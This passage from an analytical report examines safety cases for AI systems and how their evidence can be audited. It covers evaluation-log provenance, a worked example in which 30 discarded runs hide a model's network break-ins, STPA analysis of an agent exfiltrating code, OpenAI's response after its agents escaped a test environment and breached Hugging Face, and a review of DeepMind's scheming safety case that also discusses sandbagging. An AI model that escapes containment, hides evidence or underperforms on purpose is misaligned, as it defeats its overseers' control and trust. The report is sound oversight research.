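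Then someone decides what to record. A pilot might abort the strong-wind flight when the drone starts to drift, and log it as "cancelled due to weather". The store would then contain nine tests, all passed. Evaluation logs for AI models may likewise omit failed or abandoned runs.

Finally, someone decides when to stop testing. Suppose the drone gets home in strong wind one time in five. The engineers repeat the test until it passes, up to five times, and the store keeps only the latest result. The chance of ending with a pass is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The engineers may honestly believe that each failure was a fluke and that the final flight was the first proper test.

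So generation moves part of the bias from the text into the queries, thresholds and records. Reviewers can inspect a threshold, as they can a rule in Resolute. A reviewer who reads "at least 90% of tests passed" can ask why 90% and rerun the query with a different number, whereas a writer who leaves out the strong-wind test gives the reviewer nothing to question. The disadvantage is that a single lenient rule can affect hundreds of claims.

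Developers could reduce the remaining choice by fixing the rules before testing, storing every run (including cancelled ones), and logging each later change to a rule with its author and reason. An auditor could then see that someone lowered the threshold from 95% to 90% the day after the strong-wind test failed. The change might be justified, but the auditor would know to ask about it.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

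In other remedies, people argue against the system. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) provides most of the evidence from practice. Between 2010 and 2016, QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, the company asked its engineers to record every reason to think that the system was unsafe, then try to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. QNX then sent the certification body thirteen requests, in each of which it admitted a problem it couldn't fix immediately and set out a plan.

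One of the problems concerned code review. Programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check with each change. When asked whether they followed the process, they said yes, and a random audit supported their answer. When asked whether they could think of any occasion when they hadn't, some said that people didn't always publish new results after revising and resubmitting a change. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

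A query for a check on every revision could have found this problem, but a query for one check per change would have missed it, as the audit did. Comparing dates would have easily revealed another problem, that QNX sometimes sent safety-related bug reports to customers late. A third problem was that the faults engineers deliberately introduced during testing didn't truly represent the random errors that occur in use. The test records alone couldn't have revealed this, because every test may have run as planned.

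QNX's experience is encouraging, but the comparison is uncontrolled. The company changed its method on a product it had already certified several times, and its engineers had two more years of experience than in 2016. Hobbs accepts that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he gives, but points out that they didn't.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) make the search for doubts a formal part of the safety case. They call a recorded reason for doubt a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as the failed strong-wind test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the fact that the nine successful flights were all in light wind. The developers must show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case, or knowingly accept the remaining risk.

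Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they describe compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

```
            P(e | c) − P(e | not c)
weight  =  -------------------------
            P(e | c) + P(e | not c)
```

Suppose a sound drone passes a light-wind test 99% of the time and a faulty one passes 90% of the time. A pass then has a weight of 0.09/1.89, or about 0.05, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. If a sound drone passes in strong wind 95% of the time and a faulty one 20%, a pass has a weight of about 0.65 and a failure about −0.88.

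By these numbers, a sound drone is 1.1 times as likely as a faulty one to pass each light-wind test, and about 2.4 times as likely to pass all nine if the tests are independent. A faulty drone is 16 times as likely as a sound one to fail the strong-wind test. Overall, a faulty drone is about seven times as likely as a sound one to produce this record, even though 90% of the tests were passes.

The figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend rough judgments such as "low" or "high" instead. Their caution is sensible, because exact scores can hide bias. An engineer who is already confident can choose inputs that produce a high score, and the decimal places make it look objective. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve ways to calculate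 confidence in a safety case and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. Most of the proposals came with a worked example but no empirical test.

Assurance 2.0 also deals with the missing hazard more directly than a query can. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in the argument to be deductive, so that the lower claims guarantee the one above. An argument that covers every listed hazard therefore also needs a claim that the list is complete, with evidence for it. They suggest that tools could mark an unfinished step with an unsupported "something missing here" claim. A generator could add one beneath every list of hazards by default. This wouldn't tell anyone about the compass, but it would keep the case from looking finished.

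A more ambitious option is a counter-case, a complete case that the top claim is false. A generation tool could be useful here because nothing biases it toward either conclusion. Developers could run it once to find support for "the drone returns home on low battery" and again for "the drone sometimes fails to return home". The second run would search for failed tests, cancelled flights, customer complaints and analyses of old software versions. Both cases would draw on the same records, so neither would contain the compass hazard, but the strong-wind failure would be much harder to overlook.

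The CLARISSA toolset supports some of this work by recording doubts and how the developers resolved them. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, stress that a case can only set out the reasons a system is safe. If the designers had no good reasons, a tool can't create them from the records afterwards.

Hawkins argues that a better process would do more good than new notations or automation. In his method, engineers start from the hazards and write the argument one level at a time, looking for challenges to each level before they continue. His example is an insulin pump with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. After the first level, someone might ask whether the pump could also burn the patient, and the team could add that hazard before building an argument on the incomplete list.

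A tool that generates the whole argument in one run skips these pauses. Developers could restore them by having the tool wait for challenges after each level, but this would lose much of the time saved. Hawkins illustrates the method on a simplified pump and doesn't measure whether the method finds more hazards, so the evidence for it is no stronger than that for most of the tools.

Language models could supply challenges with little effort, and some of the work that Graydon and Lehman surveyed at NASA proposes this. A model has no career that depends on the approval, and it might suggest compass errors near steel bridges if its training text mentioned them. But in Yu and colleagues' tests of models as reviewers, many of the criticisms weren't worth raising. An engineer who has rejected the first forty doubts on a list of fifty may not read the rest carefully, and could miss one that matters.

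### A trial that would measure the effect

Hobbs compared notations in 2015 and working methods in 2019, and Cheng and colleagues recorded opinions. None of them compared bias in generated and hand-written safety cases. A trial could do so by giving teams of engineers the same project records. Half the teams would be told to show that the system is safe, and half to find out whether it is. Within each half, some teams would write the case by hand and others would use a generator.

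The researchers would plant ten unfavourable records, such as failed tests and customer complaints, and count how many each team reported and addressed. Suppose teams writing by hand addressed nine under neutral instructions but only five when told to show that the system was safe. The difference of four would measure the effect of starting from the desired conclusion. If the difference was only one for teams using a generator, the generator would have reduced the bias. Comparing the number of records in each safety case wouldn't show this, because a generator might include more records of every kind.

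The teams using the generator would have to write their own rules and thresholds, because the bias may have moved into those choices and the experiment would miss it if the researchers supplied them. Some teams should fix their rules before seeing the results and others afterwards, to test whether the order matters as much as Hobbs believes. Another group should write safety cases by hand while looking for reasons that the system is unsafe, since that may work as well as a generator and cost less.

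The researchers should also leave two or three real hazards out of the records, as in a trial with certifiers, and count how many each team finds. If engineers learn about a system by working out the argument themselves, teams with a generator might find fewer.

Habli and colleagues warn that results depend on the type of system and the organisation, and that few managers would pay to do the same safety work twice. A first trial would therefore have to use a small project, perhaps a single drone function that a team can assess in two days. It could detect a large change in which records engineers report, but it couldn't reproduce the pressure on a team that has spent four years on a safety case and expects the aircraft to pass.

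## Linking claims about an AI model to its training and evaluation logs

Storing every test run helps a reviewer only if they can trace a sentence in the safety case to the runs that support it. For an AI model, those runs are in an evaluation log, the full record of prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings, scores and errors. The log concerns one checkpoint, a version of the model's weights that the developer saved during training. A single percentage in a safety case can therefore depend on half a dozen records, often maintained by different teams in different systems.

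### From a score back to the training data

Suppose a developer has to show that its model breaks into a practice computer network in fewer than 5% of attempts. The safety case reports 2 successes in 200 runs, or 1.0%. An auditor who wants to check this figure would follow these links:

| Link | What joins the two records | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score → scoring code | Version identifier of the code | Someone edited the code without saving a new version |
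| Scoring code → transcripts | List of run numbers, with a hash of each transcript | The list omits some runs |
| Transcripts → settings | Hash of the settings file, copied into each transcript | A default, such as a time limit, isn't in the file |
| Settings → checkpoint | Hash of the weights | The file just calls the model "latest" |
| Checkpoint → training run | Run number and training step | Someone compressed the weights afterwards, which changed their hash |
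| Training run → data record | Hash of a list of all the data files | The team filtered the data without recording how |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can find two files with the same hash. An auditor who has the weights can calculate their hash and compare it with the one in the settings file.

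A model's name is not enough to identify the exact version. Audrey Tang (2026), who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that the "Model 4.5" people use today and the one they use tomorrow may be different models. Tang contrasts this with operating systems that have reproducible builds, where each component has its own hash.

The link to the training data probably breaks most easily. Teams filter, mix and reorder data from many sources, and the finished weights contain no readable list of that data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that widely used datasets have ambiguous or missing licence and origin information. It also warns against using a language model to guess the missing history, because the model may invent it or confirm what the developer already believes. Outsiders often can't see the records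 that do exist. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* marks several items about OpenAI's training data as "Not disclosed".

If the training data record is missing, an auditor with the checkpoint can still check the 1.0% figure by rerunning the test. The record matters more for explaining the figure. If the training data included many examples of the model refusing to attack this particular network, the low score would be weak evidence about its behavior on other networks.

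### Signatures, chained logs and write-once storage

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash. The auditor may also want to know who calculated it and when.

A signed attestation is a statement, such as "this checkpoint came from training run 318", with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the statement, but the signer may still be mistaken or lying.

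Hardware can provide stronger attestation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hashes the program it is running and signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer. An auditor can then tell which scoring program ran without relying on the developer's word, but must trust the chip and its maker.

A hash-chained log protects the order of records as well as their content. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

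```
entry 1  =  transcript 1
entry 2  =  transcript 2  +  hash of entry 1
entry 3  =  transcript 3  +  hash of entry 2
```

If someone alters transcript 1, the hash of entry 1 no longer matches the copy in entry 2. They could hide the change by recalculating every later entry, so the developer needs to store the latest hash somewhere it does not control, for example by sending it to the auditor each evening. A recalculated chain would end in a different hash from the one the auditor holds.

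Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted for a set period. It protects an original transcript from an engineer who might overwrite it by accident or an AI agent that tries to delete evidence of what it did, but it only protects the files that someone chooses to put there.

When a developer makes a record also matters. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that ties a deployed model to a verified checkpoint file but does not record which datasets or training steps shaped the model's behaviour. The paper suggests adding hashes of the datasets to an append-only log before training starts, which would prevent the developer from revising the data record after seeing how the model turned out.

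### Proving how a developer trained a model

Researchers have built many tools for keeping such records but few for linking them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring and record-keeping in machine learning. The mechanisms include audit logs, dataset histories and rules that automatically block a new model if its provenance can't be verified. The review found many designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic production settings. Most mechanisms cover one part of a model's life, so a company could have a good data record and a good evaluation log with nothing connecting them. *Atlas* (2025) aims, as its full title indicates, to track provenance across the machine-learning life cycle.

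Two reviewers independently decided which full papers the review should include. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.28), and they settled their differences by discussion, so another team might not have chosen the same 44 studies.

Even a complete training record depends on the developer's honesty unless someone can check it against the weights, and the developer may not want to share either. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ZkAudit that applies this method to training. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights by publishing values that fix both without revealing them. It then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for calculations over the hidden data,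 such as, in the example, a count of the training documents that mention the practice network.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that some methods for certifying training work only on tiny architectures, and others need special hardware. It proposes a less demanding method that checks a random sample of the training process. This method can also provide evidence that a developer did not use a particular dataset, which matters if the developer claims to have excluded dangerous material.

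Random sampling is good at catching common discrepancies but not rare ones. If 1% of training steps differ from the record, checking 300 random steps has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one step in 100,000 differs, the chance is 0.3%. Most honest record-keeping mistakes would probably affect many steps, but a deliberate attack might affect only a few. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index* warns that small manipulations during training can create lasting hidden behaviour.

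A proof of training also depends on a trustworthy description of the data. If a developer labels a collection of hacking guides "general web text" and commits to it, the proof will correctly show that the model trained on that collection, but it won't show that the label is false. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore treats proofs as a complement to provenance records, using the records to establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use and the proofs to establish which parts of them it actually used.

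### Thirty missing runs

The developer's report of 2 successes in 200 runs looks strong because the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3.6%, below the required 5%. Suppose every link also works: the auditor opens all 200 transcripts, their hashes match, and the weights are from the right checkpoint.

The auditor then asks for the scheduler's log, which lists every job that the computing cluster started. It shows 230 runs.

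| | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the report | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Discarded | 30 | 12 | 40.0% |
| All runs | 230 | 14 | 6.1% |

The claim fails, but not necessarily because anyone cheated. The testing software may discard any run that lasts more than two hours, because such runs have usually got stuck. The model may have got stuck in 18 of the 30 discarded runs, but in the other 12 broken into the network and kept exploring until time ran out. A sensible rule for handling technical faults would then have removed most of the successes.

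The 95% interval for all 230 runs is about 3.4% to 10%, so the true rate could still be under 5%. But the developer has to show that it is, and these results are not enough to do that.

An auditor who could see the scheduler's log but not the discarded transcripts would know only that the rate was between 0.9% (if all 30 missing runs failed) and 13.9% (if all 30 succeeded). Ten successes among those runs would put the rate above 5%. A reasonable auditor would treat the claim as unsupported until the developer produced the transcripts.

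This example shows the difference between integrity, which means that nobody has altered the records, and completeness, which means that none are missing. A hash chain built from the 200 retained transcripts would be intact, because the software discarded the other 30 before adding anything to the chain. Write-once storage would also preserve only those 200.

An auditor who only follows links from the claim to its evidence can't find this problem, because none of those links lead to a discarded run. The auditor also has to start from a list of every run and check what happened to each one. A query to an evidence store like RACK could do this if someone had loaded the scheduler's log into it.

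Developers could make omissions easier to detect by numbering and logging each run before it starts. They would then have to record either a result or a reason for discarding each run, and the auditor could compare the success rates of retained and discarded runs. This log would miss a test that an engineer ran on a separate machine, so the auditor would also need an independent record, such as the computing provider's bills or a log from the servers that run the model.

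A complete log with valid hashes can still come from a test that doesn't support the claim. In a test of hacking ability, for example, the practice network might be much harder to attack than a real one, or the prompt might leave out a tool that real attackers would use. The model might also recognise the test and deliberately perform below its ability. Repeating the test would make the result more precise but wouldn't fix these problems.

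OpenAI's perplexity figures are an example of both problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI has proposed using it, along with other evaluations, to set limits on how capable AI systems may become, and has published figures for its own models over time. The Greek outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that these figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Publishing the code and logs would let outsiders check the figures, but longer reasoning could still make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity.

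### Safety cases that change with the evidence

The 1.0% figure would also go out of date as soon as the developer trained the model again, because the log describes the old checkpoint. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024 to help keep a case current as the system and the evidence about it change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that maintaining such a case requires adding evidence continuously, verifying it and tracking versions.

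The simplest part is detecting outdated evidence. A tool can compare the hash of the deployed model with the hash in the evaluation log and mark the claim as uncertain if they differ. ACME's tests on stored artifacts use the same idea.

Deciding what to do next is harder. Repeating all 230 test runs could take up to 460 hours of machine time, and a developer may save many checkpoints during one training run. The developer could skip the test after small changes, but a little extra training may greatly change one particular behaviour. Somebody has to write a rule for when to repeat the test and justify it in the safety case.

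*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also lists practical limits, including too much real-time evidence and the difficulty of automatically changing an argument's structure when the model's behaviour changes. Replacing 1.0% with 1.4% is easy, but if the model learned to recognise the test network, the argument would need a new branch about whether the test still measures anything. The paper adds that developers lack common standards and would need to agree on which data pipelines to trust.

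Frequent updates can also repeat the same mistake. For example, a tool that discards long runs would do so for every new checkpoint, so its scores would be recent and consistent but misleading.

### Starting from the hazards

The chain of records begins with a test that somebody chose to run, so engineers have to identify the hazards first.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI give too little attention to development work done before testing. According to the paper, most try to justify a finished model. The developer tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe to release. In aerospace, a safety case covers decisions from the start of development, and testing is only one part. A case for an AI model might likewise explain how the developer changed the training data or methods to limit what the model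 knows about chemical or biological weapons.

They also find weaknesses in how some cases use evidence. One published argument about cyberattacks cites evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports that claim. A developer who uses the 1.0% score to show that "the model is safe to release" would also need to argue that success on the practice network is a good guide to the harm the model could cause outside it.

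AI developers pay some attention to hazards. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues tell developers to specify unacceptable outcomes and turn them into concrete threats, such as the model's weights leaving the server. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying serious risks. The York criticism, made by Feakins and colleagues of the *Safety Cases* framework, is that such work is rare or insufficient across a model's life. Besides listing bad outcomes, engineers need to work out how each could happen and which decisions could prevent it.

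*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify hazards. Mylius found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to identify hazards. STPA comes from safety engineering, and Leveson, who has criticised safety cases, co-wrote its standard handbook. Analysts use it to study how people, software and organisations control a system, since accidents can happen even when each component works as designed.

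Mylius applies STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might steal confidential code. The analysis has four stages:

1. Define the system, the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, including the people and other models that check the agent's work.
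3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause a hazard if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action.

For example, the company's security team can shut down the deployment, but acting too late could let the agent finish copying the code, and acting without cause would disrupt research. In another scenario, the software clears the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent has left itself notes in ordinary files. A test of whether the agent can break into a network might not reveal those notes.

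Mylius labels each unsafe action with the hazards it could cause, and each hazard with the losses it could lead to. A developer could extend the labels to a claim and an evaluation log:

```
Loss        The company loses confidential code
Hazard      The agent sends sensitive data outside the company
Unsafe act  A human checker approves a malicious piece of code
Claim       Checkers reject at least 95% of malicious code
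Evidence    Log of tests with malicious code planted for checkers
```

The first three lines follow Mylius's analysis, and the last two are an illustration. Mylius also describes a way to build safety-case arguments from STPA results. An automatic tool could fill in much of the structure and leave an empty box wherever an unsafe action had no test. The auditor could then follow links from a hazard to a test and from a score to the records behind it.

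STPA doesn't guarantee that the list of hazards is complete. Mylius starts from an existing threat model with 18 hazards, covers only the period after deployment, and develops four unsafe actions as illustrations. The demonstration shows how the method works and how it can reveal causes that an unstructured discussion might miss, but measuring how often it does so would require comparing the two.

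The best figure Mylius offers on the benefits of STPA comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of one service. They found defects, and doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but it concerns reliability and comes from the company that did the work. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis in future, which would save time but could bring back the omissions that language models share.

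### OpenAI's safety cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) set out guidelines for the structured safety documentation a company should produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new levels of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

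OpenAI wants developers to keep tamper-proof transcripts of what agents do, for example in write-once storage. According to The Indian Express, the aim is to support reliable investigations, prevent accidental edits and make it harder for agents to hide what they did. These are good reasons for a developer to protect its own records, but they don't address an outsider's concern that the developer, which would presumably control the storage, might save only some of the transcripts.

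A misaligned model may have written training data for a later model or graded its answers. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that OpenAI also wants developers to be able to find all such uses and, if necessary, remove their effects. An auditor who only traced the 1.0% score back to the model's own training run could miss a faulty grader in a different project.

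The guidelines also let several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, stop a training run. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines include written dissents or "pre-mortems", in which people consider in advance why a run might go wrong. This resembles QNX's search for reasons to doubt its operating system. Mowshowitz thinks fully adopting the guidelines would be a huge improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of risks.

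These proposals partly address the York criticism because the safety case would come before training continues, when developers can still change the design. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not earlier training or later deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a model's life into separate cases because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

OpenAI was still changing its record-keeping when it made the proposals. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company was improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. By October, it was using old logs to test new safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through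 its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

This evidence is useful because a reviewer with the same log and monitoring system could repeat the test. But the test used a known incident that had prompted OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring, so a live case in September is more informative in this respect. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case measures how many incidents the system misses.

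In November, OpenAI said it had put safety cases into use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. These reviews cover more of a model's life than the September guidelines do. OpenAI says the new requirements slow releases but give it more confidence. This is the company's own account, and outsiders would need to see the cases to judge the arguments.

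OpenAI also introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), it can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It operates in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works without each research team building its own off switch. A log kept at that level might also provide the independent count of runs that an auditor needs, because a team's testing software couldn't discard entries from it. That would be a different use of Control Room, which OpenAI presents as a way to intervene in dangerous activity.

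### What an outsider can confirm

Outsiders still cannot confirm that a laboratory using an open-source evaluation tool ran the public version, or that the transcript is complete. Tang identified this problem in August, a month before OpenAI published its guidelines.

Tang proposes that developers publish a hash for every deployed version of a model as part of its name, and make the model's outputs exactly reproducible. They would run the evaluations for the published safety report inside a trusted execution environment, which would record and sign complete transcripts. They would also place an identical copy of the model in escrow with a third party, who would release it later under agreed conditions, such as public models having overtaken it on every risk in question. Once it was released, anyone could use it to check the old report.

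In the example, the hash would prove that the developer tested the model it deployed, and the protected environment would prevent it from cutting an embarrassing section out of a transcript. Neither would prevent it from leaving out 30 runs, because it could run the test 230 times inside the environment and publish 200 complete, signed transcripts. To prevent this, the environment would have to number the runs and sign the total, or the developer would have to commit to a fixed number in advance. Even then, the developer could run the test elsewhere first and choose settings that gave a low score.

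If escrow lets the public check a model only after it has become unremarkable, the check comes too late to affect the model's release, though the prospect of it might discourage a developer from lying. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs in the meantime to show that the hidden model produced particular outputs. Developers can also give auditors direct access. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations see checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

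No frontier developer is known to generate its safety cases automatically. OpenAI has said it uses safety cases, but we can't tell from that whether people or software assemble them. A developer that wanted to automate the work could start with the factual lower part of the case. A tool could fill in the checkpoint's hash, count the runs in the scheduler's log, and block the claim when 30 of them had no result. People would still have to decide whether breaking into a practice network was the right thing to measure, and why 5% was low enough.

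## What outside reviewers of AI developers needed and found

Outsiders have reviewed some of the arguments that AI developers make for the safety of their models. The reviews show which faults the reviewers found and which records they needed, so we can ask whether a generator would have revealed the same faults. Developers appear to have written these arguments by hand, so the reviews can't show how auditors would fare with a generated safety case.

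### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In simplified form, the argument looks like this:

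```
Model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned
    1  Severe harm would take both top human-level stealth
       and basic situational awareness
           (expert consensus; threat modelling and examples)
    2  Model X lacks at least one of these abilities
           Stealth                  (5 evaluations)
           Situational awareness    (11 evaluations)
```

Stealth is a model's ability to avoid detection by the people and software overseeing it. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of facts such as how it is deployed, and its ability to use them.

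If both numbered claims are true, the top claim follows. The first claim also makes the second easier to establish, because DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of having each ability, independently of the other. The chance that it has the abilities needed for severe harm is then 1% if harm requires both, compared with 19% if either is enough.

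Barrett and colleagues think that either ability could be enough in some circumstances. For example, a model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions. They therefore recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

### How six people reviewed it

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used public material, including DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

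Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's first impressions influenced the others. The team then divided the work. Two members checked the logic of separate branches of the safety case and criticised each other's results. Members also drew a model of the system, listed ways it could cause harm, read the sources that DeepMind cited and judged how strongly the test results supported the claims. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases arguing that the safety case didn't justify its conclusion.

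The method came from Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield, who helped create it, co-wrote the paper. Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe. This is a good way to counter a developer's confirmation bias, but people who look for faults may overrate the ones they find.

### What the review found

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper, and in other work it had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers couldn't judge the top claim without a definition, so they wrote their own: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

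They also couldn't tell exactly which system the claim covered. "Model X" and "deployment Y" were still placeholders. "Model X" could have meant the language model alone or the language model with its tools, memory and safety controls. DeepMind said the case applied to internal deployment, which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues drew the system as 11 components and concluded that DeepMind's evaluations mainly tested one of them, the language model.

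DeepMind described three threats in prose: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers found no hazard log listing causes and severities, no numerical targets for reducing risk, and no argument that the three threats were the only important ones. DeepMind may have had such documents, but it hadn't published them with the paper.

Barrett and colleagues' most important criticism concerns the first numbered claim. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. The sources on situational awareness were also weaker than they appeared. One, a paper by Ngo and colleagues, discusses failures that don't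 require situational awareness.

The reviewers offered two counter-examples from outside AI, both accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

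The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it isn't severe harm by their definition. The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold on the estimate they cite. The examples make DeepMind's claim less plausible but don't refute it. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that its argument concerns a model acting deliberately, but a deliberate change that looks routine would only have to pass the same checks as the accidental ones did.

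Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests. They judge that the results moderately support the claim that the model doesn't reliably do what these tests require, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks situational awareness in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

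DeepMind limited how long the argument would hold, covering "immediate successors" within four months, but didn't tie the limit to any measurable change in the models. Meanwhile, developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumes are absent, because a model that understands its situation is more useful.

Some of these criticisms may be too harsh. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, but they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make one or meant it as exploratory research. A research paper doesn't normally come with a hazard log. DeepMind had already raised ten of the reviewers' 20 doubts about the argument's logic. Barrett and colleagues praise the paper for being unusually explicit about its argument, which also made it easier to criticise.

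### Would a generator have revealed these faults?

Suppose DeepMind had generated the case by filling an argument pattern from an evidence store, with slots for the definition of harm, the system, the hazards and the expiry date. The judgements below are estimates and do not come from Barrett and colleagues, who did not test a generator.

| Finding | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of "severe harm" | Empty slot | The pattern requires a threshold, though any threshold would fill it |
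| No model of the system | Empty slot | The tool has nothing to put in place of "deployment Y" |
| No hazard log or risk targets | Empty slot | The branches for individual hazards have no data |
| Sources don't support a premise | Missed | Each source exists and has a link to the claim |
| Historical counter-examples | Missed | DeepMind's store wouldn't contain other companies' accidents |
| Validity limit has no measurable conditions | Missed | "Four months" fills the slot for an expiry date |
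| Nine of 11 tests are similar | Missed | The tool counts 11 passing records |

The generator would have flagged three of the seven faults by leaving a slot empty and missed the other four. Even for those three, it wouldn't have shown that something in the case was wrong.

Even the three empty slots would show up only with a well-chosen pattern. If DeepMind had turned its own published argument into a pattern, it would have had no slots for a harm threshold or a hazard log. A better pattern could also expose one of the missed faults by including a slot for the measurable changes that would invalidate the case, as well as one for its expiry date.

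A query could find the similar tests if somebody had labelled each test with the ability it required, because nine would then have the same label. But choosing the labels is most of the work, and a developer who believes its 11 tests are all different might give them 11 different labels.

Some of the missed faults are easier for a language model to find. It could compare each cited paper with the claim it is cited to support, and might notice that Ngo and colleagues also describe failures without situational awareness. It might even suggest the CrowdStrike outage, which was widely reported. As in earlier tests of models as reviewers, someone would still have to separate the good criticisms from the rest.

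A tool that flagged the three empty slots would probably have helped DeepMind more than the reviewers. Barrett and colleagues report that many of the problems were evident when they first read the case, so flagging them would have saved little time. Supplying the missing material took much longer, because the reviewers had to define severe harm, draw the system and work out the hazards themselves. If DeepMind had seen the empty slots and filled them before publication, the reviewers could have spent more time on the argument.

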